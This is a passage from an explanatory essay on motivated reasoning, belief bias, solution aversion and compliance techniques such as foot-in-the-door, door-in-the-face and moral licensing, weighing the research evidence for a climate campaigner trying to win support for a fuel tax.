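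*Motivated reasoning* means letting the conclusion one wants shape how one weighs evidence or arguments. Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, is the usual starting point. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather and Climate Change* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) follows Kunda in distinguishing directional goals from accuracy goals. Someone with a *directional goal* wants to reach a particular conclusion, such as the one their political party holds. Someone with an *accuracy goal* wants the right answer, whatever it is, and puts more effort into finding and weighing evidence.

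A directional goal could interfere with the campaigner's argument in three places. The driver could doubt the premise and decide that scientists are exaggerating. The driver could accept the premise but mistakenly judge the argument from it to the tax to be a bad one. Or the driver could still agree that climate change is serious but change what they mean by that, perhaps to "serious, but a problem for China".

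These look like ordinary disagreement. To show that wishful thinking is the cause, a researcher has to change what people want to be true while keeping the evidence the same, and see whether their judgment changes. This is hard, and most of the arguments about motivated reasoning are about whether anyone has done it.

### Cheap cigarettes

Logic problems are a good way to study the inference, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on anybody's opinions, or even on whether its premises are true. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used arguments like this:

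1. Nothing addictive is cheap.
2. Some cigarettes are cheap.
3. Therefore, some cigarettes aren't addictive.

If nothing addictive is cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, then those cigarettes are not addictive. This argument is valid, but its conclusion sounds wrong, and many people say that it doesn't follow.

The conclusion "some addictive things aren't cigarettes" is obviously true, but it doesn't follow from the same premises. Given only those premises, expensive cigarettes might be the only addictive things in the world. Many people still say that the conclusion follows. Psychologists call this *belief bias*, the tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject arguments with unbelievable ones, whether or not the logic is valid.

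In the first of three experiments, 24 students each judged four arguments, one of each type in the table below. The researchers hid the premises in short passages written like news articles. They told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to say "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The other two experiments varied this procedure.

| Percentage who said the conclusion followed | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
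|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8 | 13 | 6 |

A campaigner with a valid argument for a conclusion that sounds wrong might therefore fail to persuade about half the audience, even if everyone has agreed to assume the premises are true.

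Logic still mattered, especially when the conclusion was hard to believe. In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises, but they accepted far more of the valid unbelievable conclusions than the invalid ones. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. They compare this to a 1979 study by Lord, Lepper and Ross, in which people accepted research uncritically if it supported their views and criticised its methods if it didn't. Alternatively, they suggest, an invalid conclusion may still be compatible with the premises, so students who couldn't settle the matter by logic felt free to rely on their beliefs.

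In the second experiment, all but 16 of the students also explained their answers aloud. Among these students, 24 of the 29 who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with 1 of the 19 who rejected it. Those who rejected it tended to bring up irrelevant information instead. They may have been thinking about the wrong things, or they may have decided first and looked for reasons afterwards.

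In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Whether students accepted or rejected one, about half accepted the other, so they shouldn't be divided into logical people and biased people. The same person seems to be influenced by both logic and belief, and which influence is stronger varies from one problem to the next.

Belief bias doesn't require a motive. The students rejected implausible conclusions, but there is little reason to think they found those conclusions unwelcome. Outside a laboratory, as Harman argued, an absurd conclusion can be a good reason to drop a premise. The students were told to assume the premises were true, but a habit that usually works may be hard to suppress.

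### Syllogisms about politics

People are more likely to want a particular conclusion when the subject is gun control or abortion. Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023), in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, ran three studies on Americans using arguments about six divisive subjects. In one argument, all expansions of health care are "wuns" and all wuns are bankrupting the country, so all expansions of health care are bankrupting the country. "Wun" is a made-up word, so people can't judge the premises from experience, and the argument is valid whatever a wun is.

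Half of the political conclusions suited liberals and half suited conservatives, and half of each were valid. Participants had described their own politics in a separate session some days earlier, so that the connection would be less obvious. These are the results at the two ends of the political scale in the largest study, which had 439 people in total:

| Percentage judged correctly | Very liberal (43 people) | Very conservative (39 people) |
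|---|---|---|
| Valid argument, liberal conclusion | 87 | 74 |
| Invalid argument, liberal conclusion | 40 | 59 |
| Valid argument, conservative conclusion | 74 | 91 |
| Invalid argument, conservative conclusion | 52 | 40 |

Each side was better at spotting flaws in the other side's arguments. Political views didn't predict how well people did on arguments about birds or hammers, so neither side was better at logic in general. Gampa and colleagues (2019) and Calvillo and colleagues (2020) had already found much the same in the United States, and Aspernäs and colleagues (2023) found it in a representative sample of Swedes. In Calvillo's research, people who tended to override their gut responses did better overall but were just as affected by politics.

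Environmentalists may also be less critical of arguments for their own side. Keller and colleagues also tested 95 German students, nearly all of whom considered themselves environmentalists. The students spotted the flaw in 65 percent of the invalid arguments against environmentalism but only 48 percent of those for it. There weren't enough anti-environmentalists to compare them with, so the invalid arguments for environmentalism may simply have been harder to fault.

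Keller and colleagues tested whether people know the right answer but won't give it because marking an argument "correct" feels like endorsing its conclusion. In the largest study, they randomly offered about half of the participants 10 cents for each correct answer, enough to roughly double their $2.50 fee. Those offered the bonus got 16.3 out of 24 right on average, compared with 15.8 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus had no detectable effect on the political bias either.

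This makes deliberate cheerleading a poor explanation, since payment largely works against it in other research, where supporters of rival parties give different answers to factual questions about things like the economy. But the failure of the bonus is also hard to explain by motivated reasoning, because paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to be accurate, which should weaken their motivation to reach a preferred conclusion. Either 10 cents was too little to outweigh their political motivation, or people were already trying their best and found the logic difficult.

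A simpler explanation is that a conservative may accept a bad argument for a conservative conclusion because the conclusion seems true. People showed the same tendency with non-political arguments, some of which had true conclusions ("all steel hammers are hard") and others false ones ("all steel hammers are soft"). They correctly accepted 92 percent of the valid arguments for true conclusions but only 74 percent of those for false ones. They spotted the flaw in 67 percent of the invalid arguments for false conclusions but only 40 percent of those for true ones. These gaps of 18 and 27 points are about as large as the political gaps in the table, or larger, even though the arguments had no political content.

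If that's right, the driver may misjudge the campaigner's argument just because "we should tax fuel" sounds false, even without any desire for cheap petrol. The effect on the campaigner is the same, but a bribe or an appeal to honesty wouldn't help.

### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

In *solution aversion*, people doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014) named it in *Solution Aversion* and proposed it to explain why American conservatives are so sceptical of climate science. The driver could have reasoned this way from the start, by modus tollens: we shouldn't tax fuel, so climate change can't be that serious.

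Campbell and Kay ran four studies, one correlational and three experimental. Their main experiment was about climate change, and Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes how it worked:

1. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures will rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century.
2. They evaluated a proposed policy for dealing with it. For some people, the policy emphasised a carbon tax or another form of government regulation. For others, it emphasised the free market, for example through innovative green technology.
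3. They said how far they thought temperatures would rise.

*Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014) reports that when the policy was regulation, only 22 percent of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55 percent when the policy was the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats. The gap among Republicans was even wider for agreement with the UN's climate panel, at 17 percent when the policy was regulation and 64 percent when it was the free market.

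Another of the experiments, on air pollution, included only Republicans. Those most committed to free markets were especially likely to accept strong warnings from the American Lung Association if the proposed policies fitted that commitment.

In their last experiment, Campbell and Kay looked for the same pattern among liberals. They asked people about violent home break-ins and proposed either looser or tighter gun laws as a remedy. When the remedy was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how common break-ins are. This is evidence against the idea that only conservatives play down a problem when they dislike the remedy, or that the tendency comes from hostility to science.

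The climate experiment comes closer than the syllogisms to the test described at the start of this section. Everybody read the same forecast, and only the remedy changed. A consistent person can sometimes reason backwards from a remedy to a problem. Take the driver from the original benchmark, who put the chance that climate change is serious at 0.5 and thought the tax had a 0.7 chance of deserving support if it is and a 0.4 chance if it isn't. If this driver somehow became certain that the tax doesn't deserve support, the probability that climate change is serious should fall to

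(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33.

The Republicans in the experiment learned nothing new about regulation, which most of them presumably already disliked. Being reminded that carbon taxes exist also gave them no reason to expect less warming.

The estimates are imprecise because the three experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. If the climate experiment had 188, and half were Republicans divided equally between the two policies, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 33-point gap would run from about 14 to 52 points, so the true effect could be modest or very large. Campbell and Kay also wanted larger samples. People have downloaded the paper more than 20,000 times from Duke's repository, but direct replications seem to be scarce, which is a problem because so many campaigners rely on the finding.

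Even taken at face value, the result leaves a lot unexplained, because 45 percent of Republicans expected less warming than the forecast even when the remedy was one they could like. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the "solution aversion" response to climate science* (2014) quotes the journalist Chris Mooney, who liked the study but warned against assuming that praise for free-market green technology would depolarise the issue. The experiment also concerned remedies that clash with people's political values, whereas our driver mainly objects to paying more for petrol. I may dislike a tax because I think governments should be small or because I drive forty miles to work, and Campbell and Kay's experiments provide much more evidence about the first reason.

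Other research suggests that people sometimes want to deny the problem itself. In 2011, Feinberg and Willer reported that alarming messages about climate change made people who believed strongly in a just world more sceptical if the messages offered no solution, and less sceptical if they did. This suggests that mentioning a solution helps, whereas Campbell and Kay's work suggests that it depends on the solution. However, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* describes the 2011 studies as underpowered and reports several replications with 6,860 people in total. The original result is too uncertain to base a campaign on.

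### The same flood with two explanations

Solution aversion can't explain the people this inquiry began with, who call climate change an important problem but don't support a fuel tax. They haven't given up the premise to avoid the tax, so if motivated reasoning is involved, it must affect what they take the premise to mean or what they think follows from it.

Political scientists have found that people sometimes accept facts but reinterpret what they mean. Brian Gaines and colleagues reported in 2007 that partisans accepted the same facts about the Iraq war but drew different conclusions from them, and Martin Bisgaard has reported the same about the economy. For example, a supporter of the government might admit that the economy is shrinking but blame a worldwide slump, while an opponent might blame the finance minister. Correcting their figures would not settle the disagreement, because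 both already have the figures right.

Bayes and colleagues describe similar cases involving the weather. In a 2014 survey in Pittsburgh, Democrats were more likely than other people to attribute flooding to climate change, even when both groups perceived the same change in flood risk. A 2018 study of extreme weather found that liberals and conservatives reported similar levels of harm, but liberals were more likely to say that climate change had made the weather worse.

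They also cite a study by Josh Pasek in which 72 percent of strong Republicans recognised that scientists believe humans are causing climate change, but only 36 percent believed it themselves. So at least half of those who knew what scientists think didn't share the view. A campaigner would be wasting time telling these people about the scientific consensus, because they already knew about it and rejected the linking premise that scientists are probably right about the cause.

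People in these cases may be reasoning honestly rather than twisting the facts. It is hard to say what caused a particular flood, and somebody who already believes that warming makes heavy rain more common has a reason to blame climate change that a sceptic doesn't have. The sceptic may be wrong about the climate but, given that starting point, is right to be slower to blame climate change for a flooded basement.

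### What someone without a motive would do

James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this objection more general in 2019. They pointed out that motivated reasoning and Bayesian updating, which means changing beliefs as probability theory requires, can be *observationally equivalent*. In other words, both can produce exactly the behaviour a researcher sees. (The Bayes of the theorem has nothing to do with the Bayes of the working paper.)

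Suppose two neighbours each put the chance that climate change is serious at 0.5. They then hear that scientists say it is. Both think there is a 0.9 chance that scientists would say so if it were true. The trusting neighbour thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that they would say so if it were false. The suspicious neighbour thinks scientists depend on alarming people for their funding, and puts that chance at 0.6. By Bayes' theorem, the trusting neighbour should now believe it with probability

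(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9,

and the suspicious neighbour with probability

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6.

They began with the same belief in the premise and heard the same evidence, but they now disagree. If the suspicious neighbour votes Republican, a researcher might well attribute the disagreement to partisan motives, even though neither of them was thinking wishfully.

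Reasonable distrust of the source could also explain the results of many of the standard experiments. In a 2013 study by Druckman and two colleagues, people thought arguments about drilling for oil were weaker if the researchers attributed them to the other party. It's reasonable to consider who is making an argument when you can't check its facts, as is usually the case with arguments about oil drilling. In a 2014 study, people spent longer reading about an energy law if the other party had endorsed it, and went on to oppose it. They may have been looking for objections to a law they wanted to reject, or they may have read more carefully because they didn't trust the party endorsing it.

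Solution aversion may have the same problem. Campbell, quoted in Duke's account, says that a proposed solution logically shouldn't affect belief in the problem. That's true if the solution tells you nothing about the person describing the problem. But a Republican who reads a forecast of dangerous warming and then a proposal for a carbon tax might suspect that the forecast comes from people who already wanted the tax. That reader would then be in the position of the suspicious neighbour. The syllogisms avoid this problem because people can judge whether a conclusion follows without trusting anyone, but their answers may reflect what seems true to them rather than what they want.

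I don't think we should accept the Bayesian reading by default, though. It doesn't explain why the suspicious neighbour distrusts climate scientists. If the distrust began because they kept recommending unwelcome policies, then motivated reasoning still played a part, only earlier. It's also too easy to invent starting beliefs that make any response look rational, a weakness that dissonance theory shares.

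It is better to write down in advance what motivated reasoning predicts and then test it on a lot of people. Stoetzer and Zimmermann did this in 2024, in a registered report with about 4,000 American adults. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results, so a null result still gets published. They found no evidence for their hypotheses about motivated reasoning. One experiment can't rule out every form of it, but this one had more than twenty times as many participants as any of Campbell and Kay's, and I give it more weight than a striking result from a small sample.

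### Accuracy when mistakes are dangerous

Being wrong about climate change does almost no harm to an individual driver, since one vote won't change the climate. This may make wishful thinking easier. People whose homes are in the path of a hurricane have a much stronger reason to want the truth. If extreme weather motivated people to be accurate, we would expect it to bring Republicans' and Democrats' views on climate change closer together.

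Bayes and colleagues reviewed the research on this and found little evidence that it generally does. Across 46 countries, people searched slightly more for information about climate change after unusual temperatures, but only for a few days. In China, people looked up ways to adapt to the heat, not ways to reduce emissions. After 18 major hurricanes, discussion of climate change on Twitter rose by 80 percent in the affected regions and then quickly died down.

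People who say extreme weather has harmed them, including conservatives, tend to support more action on climate change. But how close they were to the event or how much damage they suffered often doesn't predict their support. That makes the self-reports hard to interpret, because people already worried about the climate may be more likely to notice and remember harm.

Using smartphone location data, Long and colleagues found that people in Republican-leaning Florida precincts were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to follow advice to evacuate before a hurricane in 2017. The gap hadn't existed in earlier hurricanes, so long-standing differences between the precincts are unlikely to explain it. The people who stayed had probably come to distrust the warnings, since it seems unlikely that many would risk a hurricane just to agree with their party. People who sincerely distrust a warning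 will ignore it even when the stakes are high.

Backlash against messages in favour of climate action is uncommon, according to Bayes and colleagues, although three of the eight messages tested on Republicans in one 2016 experiment reduced their support. People who dislike a message usually just dismiss it. Extreme weather doesn't generally polarise the two parties further either, although after one hurricane in North Carolina the most engaged and strongly partisan Republicans became more sceptical, while Republicans directly affected by it moved closer to Democrats on average.

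Bayes and colleagues still think that partisan motives shape opinion on climate change, but they want researchers to test directly which motives a situation brings out before attributing the result to motivated reasoning. The campaigner can try a crude version of this test by dropping the tax proposal and asking the driver about glaciers again. If the driver now finds the science more convincing, the tax caused at least some of the doubt, either because the driver didn't want to pay it or because the science seemed to be presented just to sell it. If nothing changes, a cheaper remedy probably won't help, and the campaigner would do better to ask whom the driver trusts.

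## Whether a small agreement leads to a larger one

The campaigner could also stop arguing and ask the driver for a small favour, such as putting a climate sticker on the car, then come back next week about the fuel tax. This is the *foot-in-the-door* technique of making a small request first so that people are more likely to grant a larger one.

Agreeing to a small request doesn't logically commit someone to a larger one. A driver can display a climate sticker and vote against a climate tax without contradiction. So if displaying the sticker makes drivers more likely to vote for the tax, a campaigner can get people to accept a costly policy without showing that it follows from what they believe. Some psychologists expect the opposite, that drivers who have done a little for the climate will feel free to do less.

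### Soap and road signs

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first two experiments on the technique in 1966, both in Palo Alto, California. In one, they telephoned women from the local phone book and claimed to represent a consumers' group. They asked each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to go through her cupboards and list her household products. No men came, because the researchers only wanted to know who would say yes. The four groups of 36 women differed in what had happened three days before this request.

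| Three days earlier | Agreed to the visit (%) |
|---|---|
| Answered a few questions about soap | 52.8 |
| Agreed to answer the questions, but the caller didn't ask them | 33.3 |
| Heard about the group and its survey, but received no request | 27.8 |
| Received no call | 22.2 |

Women who had answered questions about soap were more than twice as likely to agree to the visit as those who had received no call, although with groups this small the true increase could be anywhere from about 9 to 52 percentage points. Saying yes without doing anything had much less effect. Twelve women in that group agreed to the visit, compared with eight of those who had received no call, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Telling a pollster that climate change is serious also involves saying something without doing anything.

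In the other experiment, researchers went door to door and asked people either to put up a sign three inches square or to sign a petition. The sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person asked them to allow a large "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn, and showed them a photograph of a house half hidden behind a big, badly lettered one.

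| First request | People | Agreed to the large sign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small sign about safe driving | 25 | 76.0 |
| Petition about safe driving | 23 | 47.8 |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 21 | 47.6 |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 19 | 47.4 |
| None | 24 | 16.7 |

The petition about California's beauty differed from the large sign in both subject and task, yet it seems to have worked as well as the petition about driving. Across the three middle groups, 30 of 63 people agreed to the large sign, compared with 4 of the 24 who had received no earlier visit. A new opinion about road safety can't fully explain these results. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour for a stranger come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

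*The safe-driving sign study*, Macmillan Learning's close reading of the 1966 paper, points out that these figures include people who refused the small request. Including them is correct because people who accept a small sign are probably more obliging than average to begin with, so leaving out the refusers would have made the technique look more effective than it is.

### Why a small favour might matter

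Freedman and Fraser's suggestion fits *self-perception theory*, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed soon afterwards. Bem argued that people often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, from what they do. A man who notices that he has put up a road safety sign may conclude that he cares about road safety. Unlike cognitive dissonance, this process doesn't require any discomfort. The theory also predicts that payment will weaken the effect, because a man who took £20 to put up the sign can explain his behaviour by the money.

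The other main explanation is commitment. In *Commitment and Consistency*, Isenberg and Brauer (2014) describe commitments as acts that bind people to future behaviour, because people want to be consistent with how they see themselves and how they present themselves to others. On this account, the driver who took the sticker might feel awkward about refusing the next request, especially from the same campaigner. But a wish to look consistent to the person asking can't explain the result of the sign experiment, since the second visitor was a stranger.

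Personality differences give some evidence about these explanations. *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure* (Burger and Guadagno, 2003) describes an experiment in which some students signed a letter asking the president to help the homeless. A few days later, a caller asked them to join a food drive. The usual effect appeared among students who had a clear sense of who they were. This fits slightly awkwardly with Bem's view that people rely on their own behaviour most when they are unsure what they feel. Perhaps people with a clear picture of themselves are more ready to act on it.

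The psychologist Dolinski raises a more basic difficulty for self-perception. People receive several requests every day, and grant some and refuse others, so it's hard to see why putting up a small sign should still shape their view of themselves two weeks and dozens of requests later. One possible answer is that most everyday requests, such as to hold a door, reveal little about anyone's character, whereas putting up a sign for a stranger is unusual enough to remember.

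Jerry Burger reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that several processes operate at once, some of which reduce compliance. He found that the technique works better when:

- people carry out the small request instead of only agreeing to it
- somebody tells them that they are helpful, or that they support the cause
- the small request takes some real involvement
- the large request continues the small one

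Agreeing to a small request is less likely to lead people to agree to a large one if the same person makes the large request straight afterwards, which can feel like pestering, or if they learn that few others agreed to the small one. So the campaigner would do better to thank the driver for being a supporter, wait a while and send a colleague to make the large request.

### How large the effect is

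Few later researchers have found effects nearly as large as Freedman and Fraser's. In 1983, Beaman and colleagues pooled studies with 120 experimental groups and described the effect as replicable but weak. Nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect.

A year later, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon reported in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* that the correlation between receiving a small request first and agreeing to the large one was only 0.17, even in the best conditions. In an experiment with two equal groups where half of all participants agreed, that would mean about 58 percent of those who received the small request first agreed to the large one, compared with 42 percent of the others. The correlation was 0.32 in the soap experiment and 0.59 for the two safe driving signs. The 1984 analysis also showed that the technique works only when the requests serve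 a good cause, and not for selling.

The most recent estimate is slightly higher. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) put the technique's effect at 0.44 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59) for requests to help, volunteer or give, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2.

Direct replications are less encouraging. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports replications of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to agree in general. These results are a reason not to expect figures close to those from 1966, though they don't prove that the effect has disappeared.

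### Asking for too much first

The *door-in-the-face* technique reverses the order. The campaigner makes a very large request, waits for the refusal and then asks for something smaller. In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (1975), Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues tested it on 72 students at Arizona State University. They asked one group to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years, and everyone refused. They then asked the same students to take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and half agreed. In a second group, which heard only the zoo request, 17 percent agreed. In a third, which heard about both tasks before choosing whether to do either, 25 percent agreed to the zoo trip.

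Cialdini and colleagues attributed this to reciprocity, arguing that the student feels obliged to give way because the person asking has backed down. In a further experiment, the technique stopped working when a different person made the smaller request. This fits their explanation, since the student would owe a concession only to the person who had backed down.

This finding has held up better than most from its period. For *Does social psychology persist over half a century* (2021), Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the zoo experiment at the University of Cologne, approaching 410 people. They got almost exactly the same pattern, according to SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*.

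Door-in-the-face, in which a smaller request follows a refused larger one, is a problem for the idea that people simply follow their own precedents. By Bem's logic, a student who has just refused to help young offenders should feel less like a helpful person and turn down the zoo trip as well. Yet in the 1984 analysis the two techniques had nearly the same average effect, 0.17 for foot-in-the-door and 0.15 for door-in-the-face. Door-in-the-face worked only when the smaller request followed quickly, while the delay made no difference to foot-in-the-door.

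Feeley and colleagues, in *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), found that the door-in-the-face technique had a correlation of 0.126 with verbal agreement but only 0.052 with actual behaviour, and the second correlation wasn't statistically significant. The University at Buffalo (2012), announcing the result, said the technique may get people to agree to a donation without getting them to follow through.

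The larger *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) gives correlations of 0.14 for verbal agreement, from 89 comparisons, and 0.08 for behaviour, from 53. Both are now statistically significant. If half of all participants comply, these correspond to differences in compliance of 14 and 8 percentage points. Many studies measured only one of the two outcomes, so we can't conclude that nearly half of the people who were won over later backed out. Still, a campaigner who counts promises will probably overestimate how well the technique works.

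A campaigner might therefore demand a ban on petrol cars before proposing the fuel tax. But the driver would owe a concession only to the campaigner, and would have no such obligation when voting several weeks later. The demand for a ban might also cause solution aversion, making the driver doubt the problem.

### Agreeing before hearing the price

In the *low-ball* technique, a person agrees to a single request and then learns that it is more demanding than they thought. In 1978, Cialdini and three colleagues invited students by telephone to take part in an experiment. When the caller said at the start that it would begin at 7 a.m., 31 percent agreed. When the caller got a yes before mentioning the time, 56 percent still agreed after hearing it. Nearly all of these students turned up, so they weren't just being polite on the telephone.

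Of these techniques, this one is the most like getting somebody to accept a principle and then revealing its unwelcome implications. A driver who has said "I'd vote for a climate tax" may hesitate to take that back on hearing that the tax will cost £200 a year. But the students had agreed to attend the experiment, and only the burden of attending changed, whereas a driver who has said only that climate change is serious hasn't agreed to any tax. Campaigners also can't hide the price until people have committed themselves, because opponents of the tax will keep mentioning it.

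### When a good deed becomes an excuse

*Moral licensing* means feeling free to do less, or to behave badly, after doing something good. The driver might think that having a climate sticker or a reusable coffee cup is enough. Some people fear that, in the same way, small climate measures will displace large ones.

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller made the idea famous in 2001. They gave some people the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements, and these people were then more likely to express discriminatory attitudes in an imaginary hiring decision. Unusually for this research, the first step was responding to statements rather than doing a favour. Once people had shown that they weren't prejudiced, they apparently worried less about appearing prejudiced. A large replication across many laboratories found the same effect, but it was much smaller (*d* = 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original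 study).

In *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect of *d* = 0.31. They also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers left some null results unpublished. Ferguson and colleagues describe a reanalysis by Kuper and Bott, which suggested that the true average could be much smaller and possibly zero.

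Ferguson and colleagues also criticize the earlier reviewers for including only studies whose authors had predicted licensing. This left out the foot-in-the-door studies, which also measure what people do after a good deed and mostly show the opposite of licensing. This selection makes licensing look more common than it is.

The findings are unreliable, as studies using one writing task show. In 2009, Sachdeva and colleagues reported that people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity, an effect called moral licensing. In the same year, Aquino and colleagues reported that much the same task made people more helpful. Blanken and colleagues ran three replications of Sachdeva's research, with 105, 150 and 940 people, and found no licensing effect in any of them (*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*).

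Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, picked studies at random to avoid arguments about which ones deserve attention. They had 22 doctoral students each repeat one of about 110 suitable experiments from 53 papers. The students preregistered their methods and recruited two and a half times as many participants as the original studies had. The team left one study out of the overall results because its materials had changed meaning over time. Some studies tested more than one prediction, so there were 25 findings in all.

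| | Original studies (%) | Replications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73 | 8 |
| Consistency (a good act followed by more good acts) | 4 | 20 |
| No clear effect | 24 | 72 |

If none of these effects were real, 25 tests at the usual significance threshold would produce an average of about 0.6 false results in each direction. Only two findings showed licensing, and one of those was only marginally significant, so chance could explain much of that evidence. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the five consistency results, which all concerned charitable giving or the environment, the subjects closest to the driver's case.

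The original experiments were also too small. If the replications give the true size of the effects, the typical original study had about an 11 percent chance of detecting the effect it tested. The students could repeat only experiments that work online, so licensing might still be stronger face to face.

That possibility has some support. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues analysed 115 experiments and found stronger licensing when other people could observe the good deed. An earlier version covering 111 experiments put the effect at 0.61 standard deviations for people who were observed and 0.14 for people who weren't. Both figures come from the same body of small studies, though, so they may be too high.

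Ferguson and colleagues pooled 217 results from experiments that began with a good act, whatever the original researchers had predicted. They found reliable licensing only when the later behaviour was bad, such as cheating (*g* = 0.25, where *g* is a version of *d* adjusted for small samples). They found no reliable sign that a good deed makes people do fewer good deeds afterwards. So the sticker might make the driver feel slightly better about speeding, but there is little reason to fear that it will make the driver less likely to vote for the tax.

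A popular way to reconcile the two effects is to say that they depend on what people are thinking about. According to *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), people tend towards consistency when they connect their good deed with their values, and towards licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. If so, telling someone "you obviously care about the climate" would be safer than telling them "you've done your bit". This advice is sensible but rests on many of the small studies that Donnelly and colleagues have called into question.

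### Poppies, petitions and clicks

Wearing a ribbon, signing a petition and joining a Facebook group are forms of *token support*, which takes little effort and shows that a person favours a cause. Critics call it "slacktivism" and suspect that it replaces real help.

Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza (2014) proposed that the effect depends on who can see the token. In their first experiment, which Ben Messaoud describes in *Slacktivist behavior*, researchers stopped people just before Remembrance Day and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The public support group received a poppy to wear, the private support group received one in an envelope, and the third group was a control. The researchers then gave everyone a chance to donate to veterans, and the private group gave more than the public group.

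Kristofferson and colleagues explain this by two motives, wanting to look good to others and wanting to act on one's own values. Wearing a visible poppy satisfies the first, so the wearer has less reason to donate. Someone with a poppy in an envelope hasn't impressed anyone but has been reminded of what they care about. This fits Rotella's finding about observers. If people mainly wanted to appear consistent, we would expect the opposite result, since a public commitment should put more pressure on them to donate than a private one.

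Other results are mixed. In *Fund-Raising on the Web*, a 2001 experiment with 1,008 people, participants were more likely to agree to donate if a humanitarian website first asked them to sign a petition. Tortoise (2014), a student journal at Princeton, describes an experiment in which some people could click a box that read "I support UNICEF". They later thought up fewer slogans for UNICEF than people who hadn't had the chance to click, but were equally likely to buy its chocolate.

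Clicking that box is about the closest thing in this research to accepting a premise. Making the statement was free, didn't commit people to anything in particular, and had no detectable effect on whether they spent money.

### From favours to claims

Salespeople do use a series of claims in a technique called "four walls", which Isenberg and Brauer list among the strategies based on commitment. Somebody selling encyclopedias might ask a parent whether education matters, whether homework helps children learn, and whether good reference books help with homework. A parent who says yes to all three has to buy the books, take back an answer or find a gap in the argument, such as that the library lends reference books for free. The campaigner's argument for the fuel tax has the same structure.

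There is very little experimental evidence on whether saying yes to a string of questions makes people more likely to grant a later request. Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues reported in 2013 that it does. Guéguen also co-wrote the 2001 petition study, and other researchers have since questioned the data in several of his papers, so both results need independent replication.

A better test comes from the British comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, in which a civil servant shows a colleague how a pollster can use two lists of questions to get the same person to support or oppose compulsory national service. One list starts with crime and indiscipline among teenagers, and the other with war and the danger of giving young people guns. In 2024, the polling company Ipsos put the two lists to separate groups of British adults. National service was supported by 45 percent after the first list and 34 percent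 after the second.

An 11-point gap could decide a referendum, but it combines the effects of two lists that pushed in opposite directions. If they were equally effective, each changed the answer of only about one person in eighteen. The questions may have worked by bringing crime or war to mind, without anyone inferring anything from their earlier answers. Most respondents were also too old to be called up.

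The driver's situation differs even more from the experiments on favours. Refusing a stranger on the doorstep is embarrassing, but the driver votes in private. The householders in Palo Alto had to decide within minutes about a sign that would soon come down. A fuel tax takes money every week for years, and the driver can change their mind at any election.

The steps are also connected differently. A large road sign is a bigger version of a small one, but a driver who believes climate change is serious still needs the linking premises to accept a fuel tax. A sticker provides no evidence for any of those premises. At most, it might persuade the driver that they are someone who cares about the climate, which they had already told the pollster.

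## Climate change: from belief and worry to support for action

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 72 percent of people in the United States and 85 percent worldwide believe that climate change is happening. Many of them don't feel threatened, though. About 40 percent of Americans see little or no effect of climate change where they live and don't expect much in the next 30 years.

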